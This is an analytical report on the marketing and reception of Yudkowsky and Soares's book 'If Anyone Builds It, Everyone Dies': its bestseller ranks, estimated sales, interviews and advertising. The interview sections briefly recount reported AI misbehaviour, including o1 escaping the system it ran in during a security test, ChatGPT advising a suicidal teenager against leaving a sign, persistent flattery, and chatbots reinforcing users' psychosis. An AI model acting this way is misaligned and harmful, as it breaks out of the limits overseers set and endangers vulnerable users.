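Sales by region would also be useful. The Bay Area has about 2% of the American population, so if it accounted for a fifth of the copies, the community probably bought a large share. The most direct method would be to ask a sample of buyers whether they had heard of Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI before they heard of the book. MIRI could have asked everyone who registered for the preorder events, although people who attend an author's online event are keener than most buyers. Organisations that run introductory courses could ask new applicants what led them to apply.

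None of these figures would include every reader who got the book through a supporter. In May, Soares had suggested that anyone who had been putting off telling friends and family what they thought about AI should do it that summer. Under the August appeal on the EA Forum, a commenter who had preordered the book wrote that he had used the occasion to talk to his parents about the danger, which he had hesitated to do before. He said they were more receptive than he had expected and preordered the book too.

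## What the bestseller lists measured

MIRI aimed its preorder drive at a single week of sales, Sunday 14 to Saturday 20 September 2025. The *New York Times* used that week for its lists dated 5 October, which ranked the book 7th among all nonfiction and 8th among hardcovers. The book went on sale on Tuesday 16 September, so the count covered five days of ordinary sales and four months of preorders.

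### Two ways of ranking books

The *Times* ranks books by copies sold, not revenue. Shops and online sellers report their sales in confidence. In 2004 the online magazine Slate explained that booksellers used a form on which the newspaper's editors had already listed the titles they expected to sell well. Booksellers could write in other titles, but some independent shops and small publishers complained that the form made it harder for a book to reach the list by word of mouth. The procedure may have changed since. If editors' expectations still matter, publishing with Little, Brown had another advantage, because few editors would have expected a book MIRI published itself to sell well.

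The newspaper's hardcover list counts only hardcover sales, while its combined list adds up print and e-book sales. *Bestsellers* (2004), a post on a website about word origins, explains that the newspaper also keeps advice and self-help books on a separate list.

BookScan is closer to a plain count. It collects sales data on printed books from chain and independent bookshops, wholesalers and distributors. Publishers Weekly prints BookScan's rankings, often with the number of copies sold. BookScan leaves out e-books and has no separate advice list.

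The two methods can put the same books in a different order. In the week after the launch, BookScan counted 13,621 copies of Priscilla Presley's memoir and 11,954 of *Confronting Evil* by Bill O'Reilly and Josh Hammer. *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) ranked *Confronting Evil* 4th and Presley's memoir 5th for that week. A book's place on the *Times* list is therefore only a rough guide to its sales.

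### Eighth or thirteenth

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked 13th of 15 for its launch week in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025), dated 29 September. Newspapers reprinted only the top ten, which the book just missed.

Thirteenth sounds much worse than 8th, but the difference comes almost entirely from what each list includes. Five of the twelve books ahead of it on the Publishers Weekly list were three cookbooks, a diet book and Mel Robbins's self-help bestseller *The Let Them Theory*, all of which the *Times* would normally put on its advice list. Without them, the book moves up to 8th. (The match is partly luck. The *Times* did not rank a religious title by Jonathan Cahn that was 12th at Publishers Weekly, but it did rank Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was probably too old for a list of recent books.)

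Yudkowsky and Soares did well against fairly strong competition, given that most shoppers had never heard of them. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an archive of the *Times* lists, shows at least eight new books in the top 15 that week. Three ranked above theirs: the actor Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers* at number 1, a posthumous collection of essays by the historian David McCullough at 5, and Jill Lepore's history of the US Constitution at 6. Books by O'Reilly and the actor Charlie Sheen, each in its second week, also ranked higher. Theirs ranked above new books by former senator Joe Manchin, the record producer Mark Ronson and the popular science writer Mary Roach.

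The book dropped off the 15-place hardcover list a week later, on 12 October. That list used sales from the week ending 27 September, so the book had already sold too few copies to make the next list by the time the printed newspaper showed it in 8th place. It may have stayed longer on the combined list, which includes e-books, but only one week there is certain.

Lepore's book, which had ranked two places above *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on both lists, was still on the *Times* hardcover list in the second week, in 15th place. Competition was also stronger that week because Kamala Harris's account of her presidential campaign came out and sold 170,124 copies.

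There is no good evidence that the book reached a major British list. The Bodley Head's description of the British hardback opens with the *New York Times* result. A British publisher would presumably have mentioned the *Sunday Times* list first if the book had appeared on it.

### How many copies it sold

Publishers Weekly's list for launch week ranks the books but doesn't give the number of copies sold. The magazine's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), published a week later, gives each book's sales for the latest week and for the year so far. For a book that came out in launch week, subtracting the first number from the second gives its launch-week sales. McCullough's book, for example, had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in the latest week, so it sold 9,217 in launch week, when it ranked 9th. Yudkowsky and Soares's book ranked 13th that week, so it sold fewer than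 9,217 copies.

The lower limit is less exact. Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think* was 15th in launch week, but it had been out for nearly a year. Publishers Weekly recorded 243,293 copies sold by 6 September, and the same subtraction gives 254,183 by 20 September, an increase of 10,890 in two weeks, or about 5,400 a week. If its sales were similar in both weeks, Yudkowsky and Soares sold at least that many copies in launch week.

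| Book | Place in launch week (Publishers Weekly) | Hardcovers sold in launch week | Hardcovers sold the week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poems & Prayers* (McConaughey) | 2 | 37,030 | 32,348 |
| *Good Things* (Samin Nosrat) | 3 | 22,435 | 11,775 |
| *The Biblio Diet* (Jordan Rubin) | 4 | 22,188 | 4,332 |
| *History Matters* (McCullough) | 9 | 9,217 | 5,988 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 13 | About 5,400 to 9,200 | Fewer than 3,694 |
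| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (Nguyen) | 15 | About 5,400 | 6,006 |

The book's rank is therefore consistent with sales of roughly 5,400 to 9,200 American hardcovers in its first week. Sales were probably in the lower half of that range, because the book was much closer to 15th place than to 9th. If sales fell evenly from one place to the next, it would have sold about 6,700. These figures leave out e-books, audiobooks, the British edition and any shops that do not report to BookScan, so total sales must have been higher.

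In the second week, the book was outside Publishers Weekly's top 25, where the lowest-ranked book sold 3,694 copies. Its hardcover sales must therefore have fallen by at least about a third, and by at least 60% if first-week sales were near the top of the range. Neither fall would be unusual, since McCullough's sales fell by 35% that week, Nosrat's by 48% and those of *The Biblio Diet* by 80%. The estimates for this book are minimums, so the real fall may have been much steeper, and we cannot tell from them whether it held up better or worse than other new books.

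Cumulative sales are harder to estimate. The book sold fewer than 13,000 American hardcovers in the two weeks combined. After that, the lists give only occasional upper limits. In the week ending 18 October, for example, the book was again outside the top 25, so it sold fewer than 4,913 copies. BookScan would have the running total, but it is a commercial service, and Publishers Weekly prints numbers only for books near the top.

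These estimates also suggest that preorders could have made up most of the sales that put the book on the list. The second-hand report of about 5,000 preorders suggests perhaps 7,000 by publication day, which is around the middle of the range for launch-week hardcovers. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some of the preorders were probably for e-books or from abroad.

### The same sales, a different rank

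A book's rank depends on what else people are buying that week. In the week ending 12 July 2025, an account of Donald Trump's 2024 campaign sold 6,456 copies and ranked 7th on Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* list. In the week ending 18 October, the actor Michael J. Fox's memoir sold 8,428 copies, almost a third more, but ranked 16th.

Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares did sell 6,700 hardcovers in their first week. The same sales would have earned them these places in other weeks of 2025:

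| Week ending | Place with 6,700 copies | Copies sold by the book in 10th place |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | 7th | 4,531 |
| 6 September | 9th | 5,422 |
| 27 September | 14th | 11,524 |
| 18 October | 20th | 10,696 |

The same book with the same readers would thus have ranked comfortably in Publishers Weekly's top ten if it had launched in summer, but outside the top 15 if it had launched in mid-October.

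The *Times* list would have been a little easier to place on, because many of the big autumn sellers are cookbooks and advice books. In the week Harris's book came out, 6,700 copies would have fallen between Sheen, 7th on the *Times* hardcover list with 7,562, and McCullough, 10th with 5,988. A launch one week later would therefore probably have produced nearly the same *Times* result, even though Harris sold 170,000 copies.

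Books also needed surprisingly few sales to reach the bottom of the list. The comedian Kevin Fredericks was 13th on that *Times* list with 3,767 hardcovers, and Lepore was 15th with fewer than 3,694. *Against the Machine*, another warning about technology, by the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, entered in 11th place with 4,181. The publishers' target of 10,000 preorders was sensible for authors who wanted protection against a bad week, but the book made the list in launch week with fewer than 9,217 hardcovers in total.

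### Whether a place on the list brings readers

The preorder drive made sense only if a high rank brings a book many more readers, as the publishers had told Soares.

There are good reasons to expect some effect. *Bestseller Lists and the Economics of Product Discovery* (Sorensen, 2017) notes that publishers bring out more than 800 books in an average week, more than anyone can look through, so a bestseller list gives shoppers a short selection. *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004) adds that booksellers typically moved a listed title to the front of the shop and cut its price by as much as 40%. Readers might also take a listing as a sign of quality, or not want to miss what everyone else was reading.

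The effect is hard to measure because books get on the list by selling well, so listed books may outsell unlisted ones only because they were already more popular. Sorensen (2007), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, got around this problem by using weekly sales figures for hardcover fiction and two quirks of the *Times* list.

The list came out some time after the week of sales it was based on, so a book's sales can be compared before and after shoppers could see it there. The newspaper also sometimes left out books by accident. According to Slate, Sorensen found 109 hardcover novels that missed the list in 2001 and 2002 even though they had outsold books that made it. These novels show roughly how a book with bestseller-level sales does without appearing on the list.

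Sorensen concluded that appearing on the list raises sales modestly for the average book and more dramatically for first-time authors. The Stanford article reports that the boost was virtually nonexistent for the best-known authors. This pattern makes sense if the list raises sales mainly by making people aware of a book, since a famous novelist's fans already know about the new novel.

This moderately supports MIRI's premise. Yudkowsky had published before, but he and Soares were new to most bookshop customers, so the larger effect for first books is probably the better guide. But Sorensen studied novels more than twenty years earlier, when physical shops mattered more and hardly anyone read e-books. People who buy an unfamiliar thriller because it is on the list might not do the same with a book about human extinction.

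The short stay is a bigger problem. Suppose being on the list raised the book's sales by half, which seems generous because the average effect is modest. If that boost had applied throughout the second week, when BookScan counted fewer than 3,694 hardcovers, it would have accounted for at most about 1,200 of them. A book that stays on the list for months gets the boost repeatedly. *The Anxious Generation*, one place above Yudkowsky and Soares's book on 5 October, was in its 78th week.

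So the research supports a weaker version of what the publishers told Soares. Making the list probably brought the book some extra readers, but probably not many in the weeks just after launch. Sorensen's result concerns sales, however, and MIRI also wanted the book to seem respectable to people who might never buy it.

### "Instant New York Times bestseller"

One week on the list was enough for the publishers to market the book as a bestseller. The American publisher's description now opens with "INSTANT NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER", ahead of the book's places on the *New Yorker* and *Guardian* lists of the best books of 2025. In Britain, the descriptions of both the hardback and the paperback put the same label above the endorsements from Tegmark and Fry. The paperback is scheduled for September 2026, a year after the book dropped off the hardcover list.

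An "instant" bestseller is a book that made the list as soon as it came out. The label is accurate, but it leaves out the book's rank, how long it stayed on the list, and how much of the first week's total came from the authors' existing followers. A book that spent one week in 8th place gets the same label as one that debuted at number 1 and stayed there for a year. These omissions make the label weak evidence of popularity, but they also make it useful to MIRI, because a television producer or a congressional aide is unlikely to look up the sales figures.

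Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, also bet on whether the book would earn this label. The market's creator wanted it to resolve "yes" if the publisher could truthfully print "New York Times Bestseller" on the book. In practice, the book had to reach the top 35 in any weekly category, which is easier than making the 15-place hardcover list. At one point between late August and the announcement of the lists, traders put the chance at 72%.

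They disagreed about which earlier books to compare it with. One pointed out that *Superintelligence* and *What We Owe the Future* had been *Times* bestsellers, while two similar books, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, had not, which would suggest about even odds. Another replied that at least two comparable books had probably failed for every success. A third attributed the high odds to "familiarity bias" among Manifold's users. Someone else thought people were underrating how easy it is to get on the list, and the low sales at the bottom of the hardcover list seem to support this.

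At least two traders bet against the book while hoping it would succeed, one of them explicitly as a hedge, so the price was not a clean measure of what traders expected. Another trader bet 500 units of play money on "no" because of a hostile review in the *Times* in late August. The book then reached the top ten of both lists, so the majority was right, though one result cannot show whether 72% was the right probability. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* welcomed the news as something the authors and much of the LessWrong community had "tried really hard" to bring about.

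## Interviews, press coverage and paid advertising

Far more people heard Yudkowsky and Soares talk about their book than bought it. American shops sold fewer than 13,000 hardcovers in the first two weeks, while MIRI wrote in December 2025 that the authors' appearances had received millions of views. Most people who came across the argument that autumn probably heard only what an author could fit into an interview.

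### Getting the coverage into one week

On publication day, MIRI thanked its publicist, DEY, and the team at Little, Brown. It has not said how they divided the work, when they began approaching programmes, or how many turned them down. Some contact must have begun by June, because Soares wrote that month that media personalities who do not endorse books had offered interviews instead.

The publicists had good reason to concentrate coverage in mid-September, because sales in publication week would decide the book's place on the bestseller lists, and the dates suggest that they succeeded. Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), appeared in The New York Times four days before the book. The podcaster Sam Harris released his conversation with both authors, *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), on publication day. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit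 that campaigns on AI risk, released *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025) two days later.

By publication day, Roose had also interviewed Yudkowsky on *Hard Fork*, the technology podcast he co-hosts, and Reed Albergotti had interviewed both authors for the news site Semafor. The Atlantic had published a long edited excerpt from chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted".

So much coverage in one week can hardly be a coincidence. Soares had offered in May to help people with timing, but it is less clear that anyone held back finished interviews. Spencer Greenberg released Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) on 16 October, but in it Soares speaks of the book as "hitting shelves September 16", so they probably recorded it at least a month earlier. That delay may be normal for podcasts. Nate Hagens recorded The Great Simplification's interview with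 Soares (2025) on 11 November and released it in December, when there was no launch to wait for.

Some interviews also came out before the book. In its summer newsletter, MIRI reported that Will Cain had interviewed Soares on Fox News and that Yudkowsky had been on Robinson Erhardt's podcast. MIRI did not say whether either interview covered the book, but preorders were already open, so the publicity was still useful.

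### Who appeared where

The interviews continued long after the book had dropped off the hardcover list. Mounk, for example, released The Good Fight's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* (2025) on 25 November. These are the main appearances of 2025:

| Date | Where | Who |
|---|---|---|
| By summer | Fox News, with Will Cain | Soares |
| By summer | Robinson Erhardt's podcast | Yudkowsky |
| 12 September | Profile in The New York Times | Yudkowsky |
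| By 16 September | *Hard Fork* | Yudkowsky |
| By 16 September | Semafor | Both |
| By 16 September | *War Room*, Steve Bannon's programme | Soares |
| 16 September | *Making Sense*, with Harris | Both |
| 18 September | Podcast of the Future of Life Institute | Soares |
| By 20 September | CNN and ABC News Live | Not specified |
| 25 September | *The World Unpacked*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast | Soares |
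| 16 October | Clearer Thinking | Soares |
| Autumn | *The Ezra Klein Show* | Yudkowsky |
| Autumn | Hank Green's YouTube channel | Soares |
| By December | *Breaking Points* | Not specified |
| 25 November | The Good Fight | Soares |
| December | The Great Simplification | Soares |

Television appearances are the least documented. On 20 September, MIRI announced that the authors had just appeared live on CNN, ABC News Live (a streaming news channel) and *War Room*. It did not name the CNN and ABC programmes or say which author appeared on each. MIRI (2026) added the BBC to the list in March 2026 without giving a date for the appearance, which could have been on radio. *War Room* is mainly a podcast, but a video version airs on the channel Real America's Voice, according to the encyclopedia article *War Room (podcast)*. Goldberg recommended the book on *The View*, but MIRI has not said that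 either author was a guest there.

The authors may have been on *War Room* twice. MIRI listed an appearance by Soares on publication day, and four days later it wrote that the authors had been on "in the last couple of days", though that may have been a loose reference to the same appearance.

MIRI did not explain how Yudkowsky and Soares divided the work. Yudkowsky did the profile, *Hard Fork* and Klein's show, all from The New York Times, while Soares did most of the rest, including Fox News and the Carnegie Endowment's podcast. The split may simply reflect whom the hosts asked for. Yudkowsky is the better subject for a profile, and Roose opened his with Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. Soares was already used to explaining the danger to officials. MIRI wrote in December that he, Bourgon and its governance researchers had done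 most of its work with policymakers and national security professionals.

MIRI said it had the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through "their own trusted channels", which helps to explain why the authors went on programmes whose audiences dislike each other. Bannon's listeners are unlikely to change their minds because of something in The New York Times, and many of Klein's would dismiss anything they heard from Bannon. A treaty would also need support from both American parties, which would be much harder to get if the subject became associated with only one of them. *Breaking Points*, which has one host from the left and one from the right, suited this approach well.

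### Ezra Klein and the short answer

Klein called his episode "How Afraid of the AI Apocalypse Should We Be?" Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, later played parts of it on his own podcast and argued against them in *The Case Against Superintelligence*.

Yudkowsky began with cases of current AI systems doing things nobody wanted. In one, a 16-year-old told ChatGPT about his plans for suicide, and the chatbot discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might notice. Yudkowsky said that no programmer had chosen this and that it came from "automatic number tweaking". Klein was willing to bet that OpenAI had given the chatbot rules against such advice. Yudkowsky agreed and said that this was the problem.

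He also described a security test of o1, an OpenAI model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a file, but the testers had made a mistake and the server had never started. The model then looked for another way in, found a second mistake, got out of the system it was running in and started the server itself.

Klein then asked why such failures should end in extinction. He pointed out that the book's title does not give "a one to 4% chance" that everybody dies. Yudkowsky answered that the AI gets what it most wants, which is not people living happily ever after. He compared the AI to builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap but have nothing against the ants.

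The ant heap analogy is easy to understand, but it only explains why an AI that did not care about people would be deadly. Klein had asked why disaster was so likely, which depends on whether the AI would care about people. All of chapter 4 of the book is about that question, but Yudkowsky mostly assumed in his answer that the AI would not care.

Some of Yudkowsky's admirers were disappointed too. Klein had suggested that companies can already get AI systems to do roughly what people want, and that gradual correction might take them a long way. Several sympathetic listeners complained online that Yudkowsky hardly engaged with this and replied with analogies whose relevance was hard to see. One said that a friend who was a fan of Klein could not follow Yudkowsky. Another noticed that he had used the teenager's story to make an abstract point without mentioning that the boy had died. Others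 thought he had done better than in earlier interviews. These are only a few comments.

Yudkowsky was clearer about what to do. Klein asked how he would use 15 years to prepare if he could not stop AI, and he replied, "Build the off switch." Governments would track the specialised chips, keep them in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and be ready to shut everything down after a warning. His answer covered much of MIRI's long draft treaty in plain terms.

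Newport was not persuaded. He thought the speakers used the word "AI" too loosely, so he spent several minutes explaining how a language model learns to guess the next word of a text. He also rejected what he took to be the central claim, that superintelligence is inevitable unless people stop it. His listeners heard some of Yudkowsky's best material from a host who was arguing against it.

### A longer conversation

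Soares had more time and a more technical host in his interview with Greenberg, so he could explain the book's argument more fully. When Greenberg asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares restated the book's thesis, including its conditions about modern methods and current understanding. In his next answer he used the phrase "grown rather than crafted", and when Greenberg asked what it meant, he gave examples of developers failing to correct their own models. By his account, OpenAI told ChatGPT to stop flattering its users so much, but this largely failed. When Elon Musk found his company's chatbot Grok too "woke", retraining led it to call itself Hitler.

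Greenberg's main objection, similar to Klein's, was that chatbots are helpful most of the time and GPT-5 behaves much better than GPT-3 did, so developers seem to be learning how to control them. Soares returned to the book's comparison with evolution. Someone watching early humans couldn't tell whether they cared about having descendants or only about things that happened to produce descendants, because they would reproduce successfully either way. The difference appears only when humans invent birth control. Soares argued that helpful behaviour from today's AI is uninformative in the same way, and that the strange failures reveal more.

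This is a much better answer than the ant heap, because it addresses why good behaviour now might not last. But it does not fully answer the objection. Greenberg's point was that there are fewer strange failures. If such failures are evidence that an AI has drives nobody intended, then having fewer of them should be at least some evidence that it doesn't. Soares could reply that developers are only removing the failures they can see, but then it is hard to say what improvement would count in the developers' favour.

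Greenberg also described how companies control a model by training it on human-written examples, having people rate its answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and adding written instructions. He asked why all this was not enough. Soares replied that "trying is different from succeeding" and pointed to reports of chatbots driving users to psychosis. He said that the same chatbots, when asked, answer that a person with such symptoms should be told to get some sleep, but that they respond differently in practice.

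They then discussed two difficulties that Yudkowsky and Soares usually don't distinguish in popular interviews: choosing a goal that would still be acceptable if an AI pursued it as far as possible, and making the AI pursue that goal instead of a slightly different one. Soares thought the second was more pressing for current chatbots. Greenberg suggested that a chatbot that reinforces someone's psychosis might just be seeking the user's approval, as it was trained to, and Soares admitted that the line between the two was blurry. That admission would be awkward in a short television interview, but it probably made him more convincing to Greenberg's audience, who had chosen a podcast about ideas.

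### Hank Green and Steve Bannon

One of MIRI's favourite interviews was Soares's hour-long conversation with Hank Green, a science educator with a very large YouTube following. The most detailed account of it is a critic's essay addressed to Green's fans. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) complains that Green was "outright gushing" over Soares. But the writer also thought that Green kept looking for ordinary explanations while Soares steered him towards exotic ones, and that Soares seemed to dislike some of the questions and have no answers to them. The essay does not describe those questions, so it is weak evidence about how well Soares answered.

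The writer was more worried about whose interests the interview served. The writer thought that talk of extinction helps large AI companies get rules that would shut out open-source competitors, and that it distracts people from harm AI already does. This reaction is some evidence against Soares's argument for courage. He had thought that politicians suspected AI companies of using regulation against competitors partly because safety advocates asked for so little. But this critic had the same suspicion even though Yudkowsky and Soares were asking for a halt that would close down those companies' main projects.

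The essay is also clearly wrong to claim that the one-sentence statement on extinction risk is not the document that Nobel Prize winners signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed it. Still, many people on the left share the writer's suspicion, and on its own MIRI could not easily have reached Green's audience, which the writer describes as largely left-wing.

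The essay's reading list also includes a post by someone who says the book's publicist invited them to an event, then withdrew the invitation because they were too critical of the technology industry. The essay includes no account of this from MIRI's side. The reason would be strange, since the book's aim is to stop the industry's main project.

Much less is on record about what Bannon asked. MIRI's announcement included the segment but quoted only the programme's praise for the book, so it doesn't show whether he challenged the argument or how his guests explained it. *War Room* reaches people whom MIRI's own channels do not. It regularly ranks among the ten most popular political podcasts in the United States on the chart site Podcharts, and Bannon records it near the Capitol. But he broadcasts about 22 hours a week, so one segment was a small part of what a regular listener heard.

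### Views, people and new readers

In the same fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote both that millions "have now viewed" the authors' interviews, which is a claim about people, and that the appearances had received millions of views. The second claim is easier to believe, because someone who watched Yudkowsky's interviews with Klein and Harris and Soares's interview with Green would count as three views.

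MIRI gave no figures for individual appearances and did not say when it had read the counts or which platforms it had included, so its total is impossible to check properly. The view counts on the YouTube videos are public but keep rising, so a sum made today would be a poor guide to the total in December 2025. Podcasts rarely publish their downloads, and television ratings usually cover a whole programme. A total in the low millions is plausible given the size of Klein's, Harris's and Green's audiences.

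The amount of attention behind a view also varies. Green discussed this on another podcast that November. According to a summary of Cortex's *Hank Green* (2025), YouTube counts a view after 15 to 30 seconds and TikTok after three, so their view counts are not comparable. Even on YouTube, someone who stopped watching an hour-long interview after a minute would count as a view.

It is even harder to estimate how many viewers were new to the subject. The Future of Life Institute's audience mostly knew the argument already, and Harris has warned his listeners about AI for years. Fox News, *War Room*, Green's channel and The Great Simplification, which is mostly about energy and ecology, probably reached more newcomers per view. If MIRI wanted to reach new people, fewer views from those programmes could be worth more than a larger number from Harris.

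Few viewers seem to have bought the book. If "millions" means at least two million views, there were more than 150 views for every American hardcover sold in the first two weeks, and many of those copies went to people who had ordered them months before. The comparison is rough, because the views built up until December and the sales figure stops in September. Low sales among viewers need not have bothered MIRI, which wanted people to understand the danger, but the quality of the interviews mattered a great deal, because a viewer who found Yudkowsky confusing was unlikely to read a clearer explanation in the book.

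MIRI does not seem to have systematically studied how well different kinds of communication and argument worked during the launch. In December it said it needed to hire someone to measure this.

### Coverage in 2026

In its plans for 2026, MIRI expected to produce less new content and do more to help other people who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. By March it could cite several examples. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had made a video about the book's disaster scenario and core arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting, and a two-minute extract spread widely on Twitter. Yudkowsky was also in *The AI Doc*, a documentary due in American cinemas on 26 March. MIRI had no part in making the film, but it applied the same reasoning as in its preorder drive and asked supporters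 to buy tickets for the opening weekend so that more cinemas would show it.

Soares kept giving interviews. On 24 March he was the guest on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which the centre introduced by saying that people had "stopped talking about the end of the world". Three months earlier, MIRI had written that mainstream coverage of the AI industry routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. Both could be true, since news stories can mention the risk without people discussing it. But neither MIRI nor the centre supported its claim with a count of articles or a survey, and the centre made its claim while promoting the episode.

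In July, two staff members of The American Conservative interviewed Soares for *TAC Right Now*, which the magazine listed in *TAC Media Appearances* for the week of 6 to 13 July. They introduced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as his "new book", ten months after it came out. The book was probably new to many of their readers, which is some evidence that the launch had missed some audiences.

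In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and that a Substack account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". The post gave opponents a way to connect the book's blunt language with violence, but it does not show that the book led to the attack, and Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty between governments.

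The Inquirer also reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. If he was right, campaigns like MIRI's were working. However, he had just started his own political fund to influence AI policy, and people have other reasons to dislike AI, such as fear for their jobs.

### Billboards, subways and sponsored videos

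MIRI also paid for publicity. When the book was announced, a reader pointed out in a comment that MIRI could sensibly buy more advertising than an ordinary publisher would. A publisher stops when another dollar of advertising brings in less than a dollar of profit, but MIRI was not trying to make a profit, so it could keep going for as long as it thought the extra readers were worth the money. The reader asked whether MIRI needed donations or help with this, and suggested that Google and Meta employees could use the advertising credit they get from their employers. The reply under Soares's announcement was that MIRI had a campaign planned, would be working with professional publicists and had "a healthy budget for it already". MIRI did not give the amount.

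That summer MIRI asked the public to design some of the advertisements. *IABIED* (2025), its call for entries, offered up to four prizes of $1,000. One was for a billboard in San Francisco, one for a poster in the subways of Washington, New York or both, and one for anything else useful, such as a T-shirt or a trailer. MIRI might also give $200 for smaller contributions. It acknowledged that a good design was worth far more than $1,000 and described the prizes as a thank-you to people donating their work. Entries closed on 10 August, and the judges planned to announce any winners a week later.

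The choice of cities fits MIRI's aims. San Francisco has many of the people who build AI, Washington has the officials, and New York has much of the press. They are not obvious places to reach ordinary readers who have never thought about AI, although many such people also ride the subway.

A design competition among supporters has the same weakness as a preorder drive among supporters. One LessWrong commenter thought that one proposed design looked like a film advertisement and would attract people who do not want to read a book. Another design used the line "this is not a metaphor", which the commenter thought would mean nothing to someone who had not heard of the book, because it would not occur to them that the title might be a metaphor.

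It is unclear how many of these advertisements ran. The *Media Kit* on the book's website contains files labelled as the final visual reference for a San Francisco billboard, and advertisements sized for Semafor's website on phones and computers. MIRI had therefore at least prepared both. Semafor, which is popular with people in politics and business, had also interviewed the authors, though nothing suggests that the interview depended on the advertising. The kit has no files labelled for subway advertisements. MIRI has not published photographs, dates or results showing where the advertisements ran or whether they led anyone to buy the book.

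There is also no sign that MIRI paid for videos. It wrote that content creators had made some about the book, but did not say that it had sponsored any. The clearest case of a sponsored video on the same subject is *We've Lost Control of AI*, which Green presented on his science channel SciShow after interviewing Soares. According to an essay on fromjason.xyz, the campaign group Control AI financed it. Green read out the statement on extinction risk without the word "extinction", then sent viewers to Control AI's website to take political action. The video may have helped MIRI's cause, but it was not part of the book's advertising, and the essay does not say that it mentioned the book.

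### Reviews as publicity

Newspapers gave the book a good deal of free publicity, some of it hostile. MIRI listed reviews or discussions in The Guardian, Business Insider, The Times of London, Bloomberg and The Conversation. On publication day it picked out the coverage in The Times and the San Francisco Chronicle as favourites. The book also appeared in several previews of the autumn's titles, including one from AARP, the American organisation for older people. A preview like that may be useful because it reaches people who are looking for something to read and have no particular interest in AI.

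Even the bad reviews may have sold copies. A 2010 study by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen found that praise in The New York Times raises a book's sales. Negative reviews there reduced sales of books by well-known authors but increased sales of books by relatively unknown ones by about 45%. The researchers supported the explanation that people learn from a review that an unknown book exists, and by the time they are in a shop may remember the title but not the verdict.

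The hostile review in The New York Times may well have increased sales. Most bookshop customers had not heard of Yudkowsky and Soares, and the book's title is unusually easy to remember. The review also came out in late August, about three weeks before the book, so people had time to forget its criticisms. However, it is impossible to separate the review's effect from that of everything else that happened in September.

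The sales data in that study were for novels, however, and a bad review of a novel mostly tells readers that they might not enjoy it. A bad review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also tells them that the danger is not real or that the people who believe in it are cranks. Most people who read such a review never buy the book, but MIRI wanted to influence them too. A hostile review could therefore have helped the book onto the bestseller list while making its argument seem less respectable.

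## What the launch cost and what MIRI counted as success

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that it expected no net income from sales. MIRI had accepted a loss in advance. Before publication, the authors had said that they would not "ever see a dime" unless the book did dramatically better than they expected. MIRI gave no figures for the cost or the income, so it is hard to say how expensive the launch was.

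### The budget

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 on the whole organisation, including its governance researchers and a small amount of alignment research. The communications team had roughly seven full-time employees, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and the book was its main project.

This was an ordinary year's spending for MIRI, whose annual expenses ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2024, so the launch didn't push the total unusually high. Much of what MIRI put into the launch was probably the time of people who could have been working on something else. One employee, for example, ran the communications team for about a year and a half, then supported Yudkowsky while he wrote, edited and launched the book.

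Nobody outside MIRI can work out what the launch cost. The work took about 18 months and spanned two years' accounts, some of the people involved were also meeting officials, and the publishers presumably paid for printing and part of the publicity. MIRI may not have a separate figure for the launch either. An employee explained on the EA Forum that MIRI usually looks for resources when an idea seems worth doing, rather than dividing a fixed budget between projects. Its core administration always needs funding, and it has a pool of money it can spend fairly freely.

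The most detailed figures are MIRI's projections for 2026, the year after the launch. It expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach, which covers communications and some of the governance work. Of that $3.2 million, $2 million was for staff and $1.2 million for programmes.

The projection includes $0.6 million to $1 million for new employees across the whole organisation. The existing outreach staff would cost the full $2 million a year if none of those employees went into outreach, and $1 million to $1.4 million if all of them did. A year's work by the team that launched the book therefore probably cost roughly $1 million to $2 million, and the team spent a large share of its time in 2025 on the book.

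The $1.2 million for programmes is a much less useful guide to the launch's cost. MIRI had no book to launch in 2026 and did not list the projects it had in mind, so the figure could be far more or far less than it spent on advertising and publicists in 2025. MIRI also called the breakdown oversimplified.

Without a total cost, donors cannot compare the book with other uses of the money, such as paying popular YouTube channels to explain the argument.

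### What MIRI reported

In the same appeal, MIRI wrote that media coverage was only a means to its end goal, a world in which people understand the situation and respond adequately. It then reported several signs that the book was working.

| What MIRI reported | Who observed it | What would probably have happened without the book | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th place on a *New York Times* list | The newspaper, from shops' sales reports | No place on the list | Yes |
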